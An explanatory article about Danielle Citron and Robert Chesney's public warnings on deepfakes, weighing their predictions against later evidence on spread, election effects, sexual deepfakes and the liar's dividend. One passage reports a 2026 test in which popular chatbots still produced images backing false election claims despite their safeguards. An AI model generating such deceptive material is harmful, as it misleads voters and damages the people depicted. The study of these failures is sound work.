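# Danielle Citron's public case on deepfakes: the Foreign Affairs essay and the TED talk

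## Where did Citron's public warnings about deepfakes come from?

Danielle Keats Citron, an American law professor who studies privacy and online abuse, took a warning about deepfakes to a general audience in 2019. A deepfake is realistic audio, video or imagery, made or altered with machine learning, that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. Citron wrote "Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War" for the magazine *Foreign Affairs* with Robert Chesney, a national security lawyer. She also gave a 13-minute TED talk called "How deepfakes undermine truth and threaten democracy". The essay and the talk both draw on a long law review article that she and Chesney were still finishing at the time.

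### The two authors

Citron came to deepfakes from the study of harassment. *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Citron, 2019), which she submitted to a House committee that June, lists a decade of work on the subject: the article "Cyber Civil Rights" in 2009, another on criminalising revenge porn, and the book *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace* (2014), about cyberstalking. She had also written on Section 230, the 1996 US provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. According to her website, she also advised Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, from 2014 to 2016, and in 2018 joined a Facebook task force on intimate images shared without consent. The MacArthur Foundation made her a fellow in 2019 for her work on cyberstalking and intimate privacy. She taught at the University of Maryland when she began writing about deepfakes,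 moved to Boston University in July 2019, and now teaches at the University of Virginia.

Chesney teaches at the University of Texas, where he then directed a centre for international security and law. He co-founded Lawfare, a website on national security law, where he and Citron first wrote about deepfakes together. *Deepfakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018) has one part on harm to individuals and another on national security and democracy, which closely matches their two careers. Citron saw fake sex videos as a new form of an abuse she already knew well. The concern about forged recordings of soldiers, spies and diplomats came from Chesney's field. Their later texts cover both subjects, in proportions that vary with the audience.

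### What a deepfake is, and how a GAN makes one

The word "deepfake" began as a label for pornography. In late 2017 journalists found a Reddit forum where users were putting celebrities' faces into sex videos. Chesney and Citron extended the label in their law review article, *Deep Fakes* (2019), to cover every kind of hyper-realistic digital falsification of images, video and audio. Current usage is close to theirs. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) ask whether the material is plausible enough to create a credible false impression of who did what, when or where, and whether AI materially helped to make it.

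A deepfake must be made with AI, which excludes a good deal of misleading video. In 2019 a clip of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, drew more than 2.5 million views on Facebook. Someone had slowed down a real recording so that she seemed drunk. Citron calls this a cheapfake in an interview with Boston University, *LAW's Danielle Citron Warns That Deepfake Videos Could Undermine the 2020 Election* (2019).

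*Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War* explains the machine learning behind deepfakes through one technique, the generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN is a pair of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted by training on examples. In the essay's example, one network, the generator, produces artificial pictures of cats. The other, the discriminator, receives a mixture of those pictures and real photographs and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to produce pictures that the discriminator more often mistakes for real ones. The generator's first pictures look something like static and are easy to detect. Over many rounds the fakes improve because the discriminator gets better at detecting them, and in the ideal case the discriminator ends up no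 more accurate than a coin toss. If the networks are trained on recordings of a particular person instead of cat pictures, the result is a forgery of that person. Chesney and Citron therefore predicted that access to such recordings would soon be the only practical limit on who could make a deepfake.

Even in 2018, tracing deepfakes to GANs alone was an oversimplification. The law review article is more careful. It begins with neural networks in general, including a University of Washington program that altered video of Barack Obama, and then presents GANs as a further escalation. According to *Why Fake?* (2026), early face-swapping programs used encoder–decoder networks that had to be trained for each person. In the usual design, an encoder reduces a face to a compact description of its pose and expression, and a decoder trained to draw only one person redraws it as that person's face. *Ensemble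 Deep Learning Approaches for AI-Altered Video Detection* (2026) describes diffusion models as having gradually replaced GANs as the main technique for deepfake video. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture step by step. These differences do little to weaken Chesney and Citron's case, which depends on fakes becoming better and cheaper, whatever kind of network produces them.

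### The law review article

"Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security" opens with a fake that relied little on new technology. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, a magazine video showed the student activist Emma González tearing up a shooting target. Someone altered a still so that she appeared to be tearing up the US Constitution, and the altered image went viral. Journalists debunked it quickly because the original was easy to find and the fake was poor. Chesney and Citron ask what happens when the fake is convincing and the original is hard to find.

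The first of the article's three parts covers the technology and its spread. The authors argue that dangerous technologies stay in few hands only when they depend on something scarce and physical, such as plutonium. Deepfakes depend on knowledge and data, which are hard to restrict. The authors cite FakeApp, a standalone desktop program that a *New York Times* reporter used to put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt, with 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of Pratt. The result was only semi-realistic, and the reporter needed expert help to make a better one.

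Part II sets out benefits and then harms. The benefits include history lessons in which the dead appear to speak, new kinds of art and satire, and synthetic voices for people who cannot talk because of illness. It divides harms to individuals and organisations into exploitation and sabotage. Exploitation covers blackmail and fake sex videos, whose victims the authors expected to be mostly women. Sabotage means wrecking someone's reputation, often at what they call a decisional chokepoint, a short period in which people make an irreversible choice. Their example is a compromising video of a young athlete that surfaces as a professional sports draft begins. Proof that it is fake may arrive the next day, after the cautious teams have picked someone else.

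The list of harms to society is longer and includes distorted policy debate, manipulated elections, and damage to diplomacy, military operations and journalism. It ends with the liar's dividend, the paper's term for the advantage a liar gains when public awareness of deepfakes makes it easier to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Part III reviews technical, legal and commercial remedies and concludes that none is a complete solution.

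### Why fakes would spread

A convincing forgery does limited harm to a democracy if nobody passes it on, so the article's argument depends heavily on its account of sharing. Chesney and Citron begin with the information cascade, in which people pass on a claim without checking it because others have, making it look more credible with each share. A viewer who doubts a clip may see that thousands have shared it, assume somebody checked it, and share it too, when possibly nobody has. True claims also spread this way, and Chesney and Citron credit cascades with helping Black Lives Matter and the Parkland students' movement.

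They add that negative and novel claims attract more attention than dull or reassuring ones, and that people remember negative ones longer. Filter bubbles then keep corrections out, because users and platform algorithms fill feeds with views the users already hold. The article cites a study in which Facebook users who had consumed a fake story almost never read a fact-check that might have debunked it.

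The authors had better evidence for the pull of novelty, from a Twitter study published in *Science* in March 2018. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral examined about 126,000 rumour cascades from 2006 to 2017, which some 3 million people had tweeted more than 4.5 million times. (They use "cascade" in a narrower sense, for an unbroken chain of retweets from a single origin.) Six fact-checking organisations had ruled on the rumours and agreed 95 to 98% of the time. Falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true claims, even after the researchers allowed for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They rarely reached more than 1,000, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000.

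Automated accounts sped up true and false news equally, so they did not explain the difference in spread. The researchers also compared the rumours with a sample of the tweets that about 5,000 users had seen in the 60 days before retweeting, and found the false rumours markedly more novel than the true ones. Replies to the false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust. Vosoughi and his co-authors do not claim that novelty causes the retweets.

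Chesney and Citron get two details of this study wrong. They date the data to 2006–2010, and they report that falsehoods reached people ten times faster than accurate stories. The study's tenfold figure measures depth, the number of retweet steps from the original tweet. Falsehoods got 19 steps out nearly ten times faster than the truth got 10 steps out, but they reached people only six times faster. Applying the findings to deepfakes matters more than either error, because the study covered claims of every kind, in text, photographs and links, and did not single out fabricated video. The idea that a deepfake would travel at least as well as an ordinary false rumour was still a guess in 2018, though a reasonable one.

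### From blog post to TED stage

The *California Law Review* published the article in December 2019, after nearly everything that drew on it. The Lawfare post came out on 21 February 2018. Chesney and Citron dated their draft of the article 14 July 2018 and posted it online a week later. In October they published a policy brief with the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank that publishes *Foreign Affairs*. The *Foreign Affairs* essay went online in December 2018, ahead of the January/February 2019 issue. Citron testified to the House Intelligence Committee on 13 June 2019 and gave her talk at a TED conference in Edinburgh on 23 July. TED released the recording on 11 September.

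Some of the scholarship grew out of a blog post, and the public works are not a summary of finished scholarship. All nine of the imagined deepfakes in the post reappear, some slightly reworded, in the article's list of eleven. One of them, a white police officer shouting racial abuse, also appears in the essay and the testimony. The post also suggests a service that would track its customers' lives so that they could disprove fakes, and it raises the worry that people would start to disbelieve true recordings. The post does not name this worry, but by October Chesney and Citron were using the phrase "liar's dividend" for it in *Disinformation on Steroids*, their Council on Foreign Relations brief.

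The *Foreign Affairs* essay, written for general readers, leaves out much of the article. It fills nine pages in print, against 68 for the article's online version. Chesney and Citron give information cascades one sentence. They omit the Twitter study and state only that falsehoods can spread faster than ever. They cover benefits, pornography and blackmail in a single paragraph, and leave out the expectation that most victims of fake sex videos would be women. In the same paragraph they suggest that the most frightening uses may lie in politics and international affairs, a natural emphasis for the magazine's readers. Six months later, when Citron testified before the House committee without Chesney, she began with the sex videos and two women who had been targets of them.

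Simplifying also made the threat sound closer. In the testimony, Citron mentioned a Reddit user who wanted to make a fake of an ex-girlfriend and wondered whether 30 photographs would be enough. In the interview with Boston University a few months later, she stated as fact that someone with 30 pictures of her could create a video of her doing something she never did. The essay had warned that indistinguishable fakes could come "soon", and in the interview she gave a timeframe of nine months.

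Danielle Citron's TED talk has had more than 3.6 million views, according to her website, though that figure counts plays and doesn't measure how many people were persuaded. On 30 October 2020, four days before the US presidential election, the public radio programme TED Radio Hour opened an episode called "Warped Reality" with *What Happens In A World Where Fake Becomes Real?*, a segment on Citron. The magazine Majalla republished the Foreign Affairs essay in English, and in July 2019 a journal of Taiwan's defence ministry ran a Chinese translation. The translation stops after the technical fixes, omitting the pages on law and the ending, in which Chesney and Citron say democracies will have to learn to live with lies.

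## What did the Foreign Affairs essay warn of, and has it happened?

In "Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War," Chesney and Citron start from the claim that people believe audio and video because recordings make them firsthand witnesses to an event, so they no longer have to decide whether to trust someone else's account. A newspaper story about a general burning a Koran is only as credible as the newspaper, but a video seems to let viewers see the act for themselves. A forger who can make such a video benefits from the trust people place in recordings.

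### The essay's argument

Chesney and Citron imagine a video of an American general in Afghanistan burning a Koran, another in which the Israeli prime minister seems to reveal a plan for political assassinations in Tehran, and an audio clip of Iranian officials plotting to kill Sunni leaders in a province of Iraq. They chose recordings that could start violence in places already close to it, which fits the essay's emphasis on politics and international affairs.

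Chesney and Citron concede that political forgery is old. American tabloids used misleading stories about the explosion of the USS *Maine* in 1898 to incite the public to war with Spain, and Photoshop later made doctoring a picture as easy as forging text. In their view, deepfakes are new in combining high quality, persuasive formats and resistance to detection. Hollywood studios and the best-funded intelligence agencies could already fake a convincing video, but Chesney and Citron expected that nearly anyone with enough interest and some idea of where to go for help would soon be able to do the same.

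Fakes would also face fewer checks before reaching an audience. For much of the twentieth century, a fairly small number of newspapers, magazines and broadcasters managed what reached the public, and journalists set standards for checking it. By 2018, many people got their news from social media, where users supply the material and information cascades can spread a false claim widely. The essay cites Russia's 2016 campaign, in which fake accounts posing as Black Lives Matter supporters posted material meant to stoke racial tension. Chesney and Citron thought a fake video would be more vivid than such posts, so people would be more likely to share it.

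Citron and Robert Chesney expected deepfakes to be particularly useful to insurgents and terrorists, who had lacked the resources to make and distribute credible fake recordings. An affiliate of the Islamic State could fake a video of an American soldier shooting civilians, or discussing a plan to bomb a mosque, and use it to recruit. Such a video would be especially hard to debunk among viewers who already distrusted the person in it.

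This warning combines three claims that need separate evidence: that convincing fakes would become easy to make, that they would circulate widely, and that they would change events, even the result of an election.

### The Macron confession and the decisional chokepoint

The essay's main example is the French presidential election of May 2017. On the eve of the vote, Russian hackers released a cache of stolen documents, many of them doctored, to damage Emmanuel Macron. Macron won anyway. Chesney and Citron say the leak failed because the documents were rather boring and because French law prohibits election coverage in the 44 hours before a vote. They then imagine a convincing video, released on social media 24 hours before the election, in which Macron appears to admit to corruption. They thought it might have been impossible to debunk in time. A forger can make the content as scandalous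 as they like, and most countries have no such blackout.

*Deep Fakes*, their law review article, adds other reasons for the failure. The hackers' poor tradecraft made the attack easy to trace. Macron's team had planted false documents in its own systems, which made everything in the leak suspect. The hackers also mistimed the release, which gave the campaign and the media enough time to find the flaws. A video confession would have been less dull than the leaked material, but the campaign would still have expected an attack and prepared for one.

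Timing matters because an election, like the sports draft in the article's other example, is a "decisional chokepoint", a short period in which people make a decision they can't easily reverse. A fake has to appear early enough to spread but too late to be discredited before the vote. Suppose a clip needs six hours to reach most of its audience, and the campaign and journalists need a day to discredit it. The attacker then has to release it between 24 and six hours before the polls close. If the campaign can discredit the clip within an hour, that opportunity disappears. Early and postal voting also limit the damage, since a video can't change ballots already cast.

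The article applies the same idea to diplomacy. A fake that appears during a summit could anger the public so much that a leader can no longer sign an agreement. Chesney and Citron think the intelligence agencies of the most capable governments would usually judge such a fake sensibly, but they worry that public anger would leave a government few options even if its own experts had doubts.

They conclude that well-timed fakes are "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". That prediction has no date, so an election without a damaging deepfake cannot refute it. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, considers success far less certain, because a deepfake has to come at the right time and also catch enough of a fragmented online audience's quickly shifting attention.

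### Convincing fakes did become easy to make

In 2019, Citron told Boston University that the technology was nine months away, a period that ended before the 2020 presidential election. She had worried that someone would use an undetectable fake to tip that election on its eve. Afterward, Nieman Lab reported that deepfakes had not played the role some had feared. Truly convincing ones were still relatively difficult to make, and putting a made-up quotation on someone's photograph took much less work.

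Fake voices became cheap first. In January 2024, about 20,000 people in New Hampshire received a robocall that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to urge them to skip the state's primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the man who made the audio, a New Orleans street magician, said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1.

Two years later Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, described his laboratory's perception tests in Science Friday's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026). The researchers gave people equal amounts of real and fake material. People did no better than chance with still images, and they mistook cloned voices for the real speaker. They did slightly better than chance on video, but Farid expected that advantage to be gone in six months. He needed one photograph and ten seconds of speech to imitate someone.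 Citron was right about where the technology was heading, but her forecast was several years too early.

Ordinary chatbots now do some of this work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular ones in 2026 to see whether they would make images supporting false election claims. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the safeguards still had significant flaws. Most of the chatbots also failed to recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

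### How widely they circulate

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January 2026. At first the public had no pictures of him in custody, and people filled the gap with fakes. One showed him getting off an aircraft with American soldiers. It contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that a single Spanish post of this image had 2.6 million views. Portugal's Chega party and a Polish member of the European Parliament shared it, and several online outlets presented it as real. Another fake, of Maduro in white pyjamas on a military plane, had more than 4.6 million views. *AI and outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro capture* (Chopra, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation,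 counted over 14 million views on X in under two days for seven fabricated or misrepresented images and videos.

These figures support the prediction about circulation, but many of the fakes misled people about very little. Maduro really was in American custody, and a NewsGuard analyst told Chopra that many of the visuals did not drastically distort the facts. Some of the misleading material was not made with AI. Users passed off a 2003 photograph of Saddam Hussein's capture as one of Maduro's, and Donald Trump shared a video of Los Angeles students running in their underwear as if it showed Venezuelans celebrating.

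A fake image of the mausoleum of Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, was potentially more serious. Someone used AI to add bomb damage to a 2013 photograph of the building, while false claims of an American strike on it spread in several languages. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, shared the claim. The Hugo Chávez Foundation then posted a video of the building intact. The episode comes close to the essay's opening scenarios, since it involved fabricated evidence of a military outrage and a head of state who repeated the story.

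In elections, deceptive deepfakes have been less common than the essay might lead a reader to expect. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI that WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One was by a Californian candidate with laryngitis, who openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. They estimated that material similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cite a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the US election, in which cheapfakes, made without AI, were seven times as common as AI-generated content. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the WIRED collection may have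 missed many cases, although a separate list by the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because hidden attacks carry legal and reputational risks. NPR (2024) reported that Indonesia's Golkar party published a deepfake of the dictator Suharto endorsing its candidates. Suharto had died in 2008, so the video could hardly pass as real.

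American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements. AI-generated advertisements do not necessarily contain deepfakes of real people. Even when one does, a campaign that promotes it weeks before the vote gives its opponent time to respond, and the forger in the Macron scenario would avoid giving that time.

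### Whether they change outcomes

The best-known wartime deepfake failed to stop Ukraine from fighting. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion, a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms briefly appeared on the website of the news channel Ukraine 24, then spread on Telegram and other platforms. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes how Zelensky's office immediately disowned the video and pointed out that it had warned of such a fake before the war. This fake was fairly easy to counter, however, because Zelensky had the trust of his public and could respond at once. An insurgent group with a fake of an American soldier would be addressing people who already distrusted the Americans.

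Byman and colleagues also discuss Gabon, where the president gave a stilted, expressionless address that some people suspected was a deepfake. His critics questioned his ability to rule, and the military attempted a coup. The president may simply have been ill. The video may have contributed to the coup attempt even if it was real, because people were unsure whether it was.

The closest match to the Macron scenario happened in Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both said it was fake. The clip circulated during the country's 48-hour pre-election silence, which made it harder to rebut by restricting what the media could say. Chesney and Citron had treated a similar blackout in France as a protection. Šimečka's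 party finished second, about five percentage points behind Robert Fico's Smer. The result alone does not show whether the clip lost the party any votes.

Evidence from the 2024 elections mostly points to small effects. The Alan Turing Institute found almost no sign that AI had affected the European elections it studied, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. In the United States, Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes a general consensus that AI was not widely used to deceive voters in the general election, but warns that researchers had only limited evidence. The Biden robocall reached thousands of people, but its effect on turnout is unknown.

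The 2026 midterms were a harder test because there were many more deepfakes. James Talarico, a Democrat, was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year and won his Senate race in Texas. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that the ads did not change voters' minds. Talarico's victory doesn't show how many votes he lost because of the fakes, but it does show that a candidate can be the target of many deepfakes and still win.

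### Do deepfakes deceive more than other lies?

Election results have too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of one video. Experiments can isolate it, and can also test the essay's premise that nothing persuades quite like a recording. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made new deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor. In autumn 2020 they showed a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans a Facebook-like feed with real news about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about the candidate Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, fake audio, text or a comic impersonation. Other participants saw an ordinary attack advertisement or no fake news.

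The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The differences were not statistically significant. The video also lowered opinions of Warren, but not significantly more than the other fakes or even the attack advertisement. These results undermine the idea that video is especially deceptive, but they are not reassuring about false news in general, since every format deceived more than 40% of people. At least one other experiment, which used three false news videos, found that people thought stories more credible as video than as text or audio.

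In a second task the same participants tried to pick out deepfakes from a set of eight news videos. Only 21% correctly identified a fake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% identified a fake of Trump announcing his resignation before the election. This is a problem for the Macron scenario. Chesney and Citron expected more salacious deepfakes to spread further because people like to share shocking things, but people were also more likely to recognise the shocking ones as fake. A forger may therefore have to make a clip less damaging for people to believe it.

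All this involved technology from 2020 and professional help. Gillian Murphy and colleagues later tested homemade deepfakes in "An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream". PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that amateur fakes could fool people too, but again may have been no better at it than plain text.

A deepfake may do damage even when people don't believe it. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues ran a three-part experiment in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate politician Sybrand Buma gave an anti-immigrant speech. Participants found the fakes much less believable than real videos, but their opinions of the two politicians still fell, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade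 political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters. A fact-check made people believe the video even less but did not restore the politician's reputation. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

### The sceptics' case

Jeffrey Westling, a technology policy writer, was among the early critics of the alarm. He argued in 2019 that society adapts to new forms of forgery, and questioned whether realism matters as much as people assume. In Techdirt's *Deception & Trust* (2019), he pointed out that people judge online material partly by who shares it and tend to reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs. For example, genuine photographs showed a smaller crowd at Trump's 2017 inauguration than at an earlier one, but many Trump supporters still claimed that the picture of Trump's showed more people.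 He took this as a reason to think that a fake would not necessarily persuade people just by being realistic.

Kapoor and Narayanan extend this argument to demand. People look for claims that suit their existing views, they argue, so many new fakes would mostly compete for the attention of partisans who already agree with them. A crude edit is good enough for that audience, and even the best deepfake is unlikely to persuade the other side. They also note that alarm about new forgery tools goes back over a century. A 1912 bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to edit a photograph of someone without their consent.

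This argument is strong against the fear that deepfakes will convert large numbers of voters, and the 2024 and 2026 elections support it. It is weaker against the essay's examples of incitement. A fake of a general burning a Koran only has to make people who are already hostile to the United States angry enough to act, and Westling's point about prior beliefs suggests that they would be the easiest to convince. Kapoor and Narayanan say that their analysis may apply best to polarised, close elections in which the main parties are equally able to reach voters. The examples from Ukraine and Venezuela did not lead to the kind of violence Chesney and Citron imagined, but they are too few to rule it out.

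The experiment by Hameleers's team also weakens the argument from adaptation. Its participants had adapted, in that they mostly doubted the fakes, but they still thought less of the politicians afterwards. A loss of support that fades within a week would matter little in the middle of a long campaign, but it could matter a good deal if the video appeared the day before a close election, the situation the decisional chokepoint describes. The researchers used only two politicians and rather extreme speeches, and they recommend repeating the test during a live campaign.

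## What did the TED talk argue, and do liars profit from doubt?

The *Foreign Affairs* essay is mostly about people who believe forgeries. In her TED talk, Citron paired that problem with a second one: "Not only do we believe fakes, we are starting to doubt the truth." The two are hard to address together because a warning that protects people from a fake may also make them suspicious of a real recording.

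### What Citron told the TED audience

In *How Deepfakes Undermine Truth and Threaten Democracy*, Citron (2019) argued that deepfakes can seriously harm both individuals and society. According to TED's notes on the talk, she was concerned with people who use them to stoke violence against minorities or to defame politicians and journalists. Such uses were spreading as the tools became easier to get and the results more realistic.

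Citron connected these harms to democracy, which depends on people being able to establish what is true. Technologists expected that AI would soon make fake and real video impossible to tell apart, and she asked how truth could then emerge from a "marketplace of ideas" full of deepfakes. The phrase comes from arguments about free speech and refers to the theory that true claims will beat false ones in open competition. That theory assumes people can examine the evidence. If they can't, Citron feared, they may do what is easiest and believe what they already want to. She called for new laws and public education, and thought technology alone could not solve the problem.

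The essay opens with a general, a prime minister and Iranian officials. The talk, as TED summarises it, is more about invaded privacy, ruined lives and public trust. Citron had made a similar choice six weeks before the talk, when she told the House Intelligence Committee that she would concentrate on concrete harms "in the here and the now" and left elections and public safety largely to another witness.

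### The attack on Rana Ayyub

In 2019 Citron repeatedly told the story of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist who has reported on official corruption and attacks on religious minorities. In April 2018 someone put Ayyub's face into a pornographic video, which spread quickly across Indian social media.

Ayyub gave her own account in an interview that The World (2019), an American radio programme, published on the day Citron testified. A contact warned her on WhatsApp that he was about to send something disturbing. She stopped watching the video after three or four frames. The hair and body were not hers, but she thought most people would look only at the face. Within hours she was receiving screenshots. She vomited, had palpitations for two days and went to hospital. She said a leader of India's ruling party, the BJP, had shared the video on Twitter, and that it was shared some 200,000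 times. She blamed the party for circulating it but never found out who had made it.

Citron gave her version at a June hearing, transcribed in the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). She said the video had reached millions of phones on the first day, and that rape threats followed on the next, along with Ayyub's home address and the suggestion that she was available for sex. Ayyub could not work, Citron said, and withdrew from online platforms for several months. Ayyub herself spoke of two to three months away from Twitter and Facebook. In November, on the Deep Background podcast episode *Truth in the Time of Deepfakes* (2019), Citron said the video had reached something like half the phones in India.

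United Nations human rights experts described a different order of events from Citron's while the attack was still going on. According to their *Call on India to protect journalist Rana Ayyub* (2018), the abuse intensified after a tweet of 20 April falsely quoted her as supporting child rapists. People then sent her messages calling for her gang rape and murder, and someone posted her phone number and address. The experts linked those threats to the tweet and said the fake video set off new ones. Their statement came about a month after the tweet, so its sequence is probably more reliable than Citron's retelling a year later.

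The campaign against Ayyub had already intensified over a made-up quotation, which takes no machine learning, before the deepfake appeared. Nobody can therefore say how much harm the video would have done alone. But Ayyub was used to threats, and she told The World that the video broke her after years of other tactics had failed to.

She also said police in New Delhi refused to register her complaint, telling her it was "just a porn video". The UN experts reported that police began investigating the threats ten days after she complained, but that she had reportedly received no protection. The two accounts may refer to different complaints. The threats have continued. PEN International's *Rana Ayyub* describes a series of death threats against her and her father in November 2025, after she commented publicly on the 1984 violence against Sikhs.

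Ayyub knew the video was fake, and it still made her ill. On the podcast, the host, Noah Feldman, asked Citron whether a label saying "this is a deepfake" would solve the problem. She thought a label might repair some of the damage to a person's reputation, but not the invasion of what she calls sexual privacy, because the victim has still lost control over whether and how other people see them sexually. The experiments on political deepfakes mostly measure whether viewers believe a video or what they think of the politician afterwards, and neither measure captures this harm.

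### Who the targets are

Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, estimated in 2019 that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. The estimate shows that most makers of deepfakes were using the technology for pornography while the public argument was largely about elections, but it does not measure how many people watched the videos or how much harm they did.

Politicians are among the people depicted in sexual deepfakes. The American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* reports more than 35,000 instances of such material depicting 26 members of the US Congress. Women were disproportionately affected. In *Deepfaked If You Do, Deepfaked If You Don't*, Martone (2024), founder of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, an American campaign group, describes becoming a target of deepfake pornography after speaking publicly against it. Martone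 says that advocates, lawmakers and candidates who support legislation on digital sexual violence are especially likely to be attacked in this way. This is a campaigner's testimony, and it can't establish how often such attacks silence anyone.

In early 2026, people used Grok, a mainstream chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate images of real people without their consent. This prompted Science Friday's discussion with Hany Farid and the journalist Samantha Cole. Abusers could now make such images by asking a chatbot, whereas FakeApp had needed more than a thousand pictures of each face in 2018.

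Chesney and Citron suggested in the essay that the most frightening uses of deepfakes "may well be" in politics and international affairs. This ranking looks wrong if judged by the harm to people so far, because deceptive political deepfakes have had small or unmeasured effects on elections, while sexual deepfakes have injured identifiable people. The ranking is easier to defend as a claim about the worst case, since a single fake that started a war would do more harm than a great many others, though none has done so since the essay appeared.

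The essay also treats pornography and politics as separate subjects, a division that has become harder to defend. Ayyub was a political reporter, and she believed the people who shared the video were punishing her for her reporting. The women in Congress are politicians. In these cases the sexual fakes were also political, and their makers didn't need anyone to believe the fakes were real.

### How the liar's dividend works

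The liar's dividend can arise without anyone making a deepfake. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician whose misconduct is caught in a genuine recording can say the recording is fake. Some people then doubt it, and the politician keeps support that would otherwise have been lost. In remarks reproduced in Stanford CIS's *How Deepfakes Scramble Our Sense of True and False*, Citron put the liar's side this way: "Well, you can't believe anything."

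Awareness of deepfakes can make a politician's denial easier to believe, even when the recording is real. Suppose a viewer thinks that one in 100 recordings of this kind is fake. A guilty politician and an innocent one would both deny that the recording is real, so the denial is weak evidence, and the viewer remains about 99% sure that the recording is real. If years of news about deepfakes have raised the viewer's estimate to one in four, the same denial leaves the viewer only about 75% sure of the same recording.

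Adam Schiff, the committee's chairman, used the term "liar's dividend" when he opened the June 2019 hearing, months after the essay introduced it to general readers. He described it as the benefit deceptive people get as the public finds it harder to tell what is true.

The essay's example is the *Access Hollywood* tape of 2016, in which Donald Trump brags about groping women. Chesney and Citron ask readers to imagine how much more easily he could have disputed the tape if deepfakes had been common then. On Deep Background, Citron said that Trump had since tried roughly this, suggesting that the voice might not be his. This was a poor test of the excuse, because a politician has to use it straight away and Trump had already admitted to taking part in the conversation.

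*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes two cases from 2017. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of himself making derogatory comments about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. He gave his supporters an enemy to unite against by accusing his opponents of releasing the recordings to hijack a ceremony for Martin Luther King Day. When pictures of police violence in Catalonia appeared, Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, gave everyone a reason to be unsure about them by saying that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people should be patient.

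Neither man needed deepfakes for this. The word only came into use late that year, so the tactic is older than the technology, and the question is whether deepfakes have made it work better. Later cases are harder to classify. People disputed whether a sex video that appeared to show João Doria, a Brazilian governor, was genuine, and such a dispute can help the person in the video whether or not it is real. In Gabon, by contrast, doubt about a possibly genuine address hurt the president who gave it.

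### Do false denials work?

The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about one of four real scandals involving US politicians. Some then read a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by blaming opponents, much as Dastis and Fouts had done. The researchers compared these responses with silence, an apology and a plain denial. Across all five studies, 11,820 participants read about the scandal, and in two of the studies another 3,467 watched it on video.

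When a scandal was reported in writing, politicians gained support by falsely calling the report misinformation. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that in one of the studies, 44% of people who only read about the scandal disagreed that they would support the politician, compared with between 32% and 34% of those who also read the false claim. The claim helped among the politician's opponents as well as supporters, and it gained more support than saying nothing or apologising. In a further experiment, a fact-check could cancel the gain.

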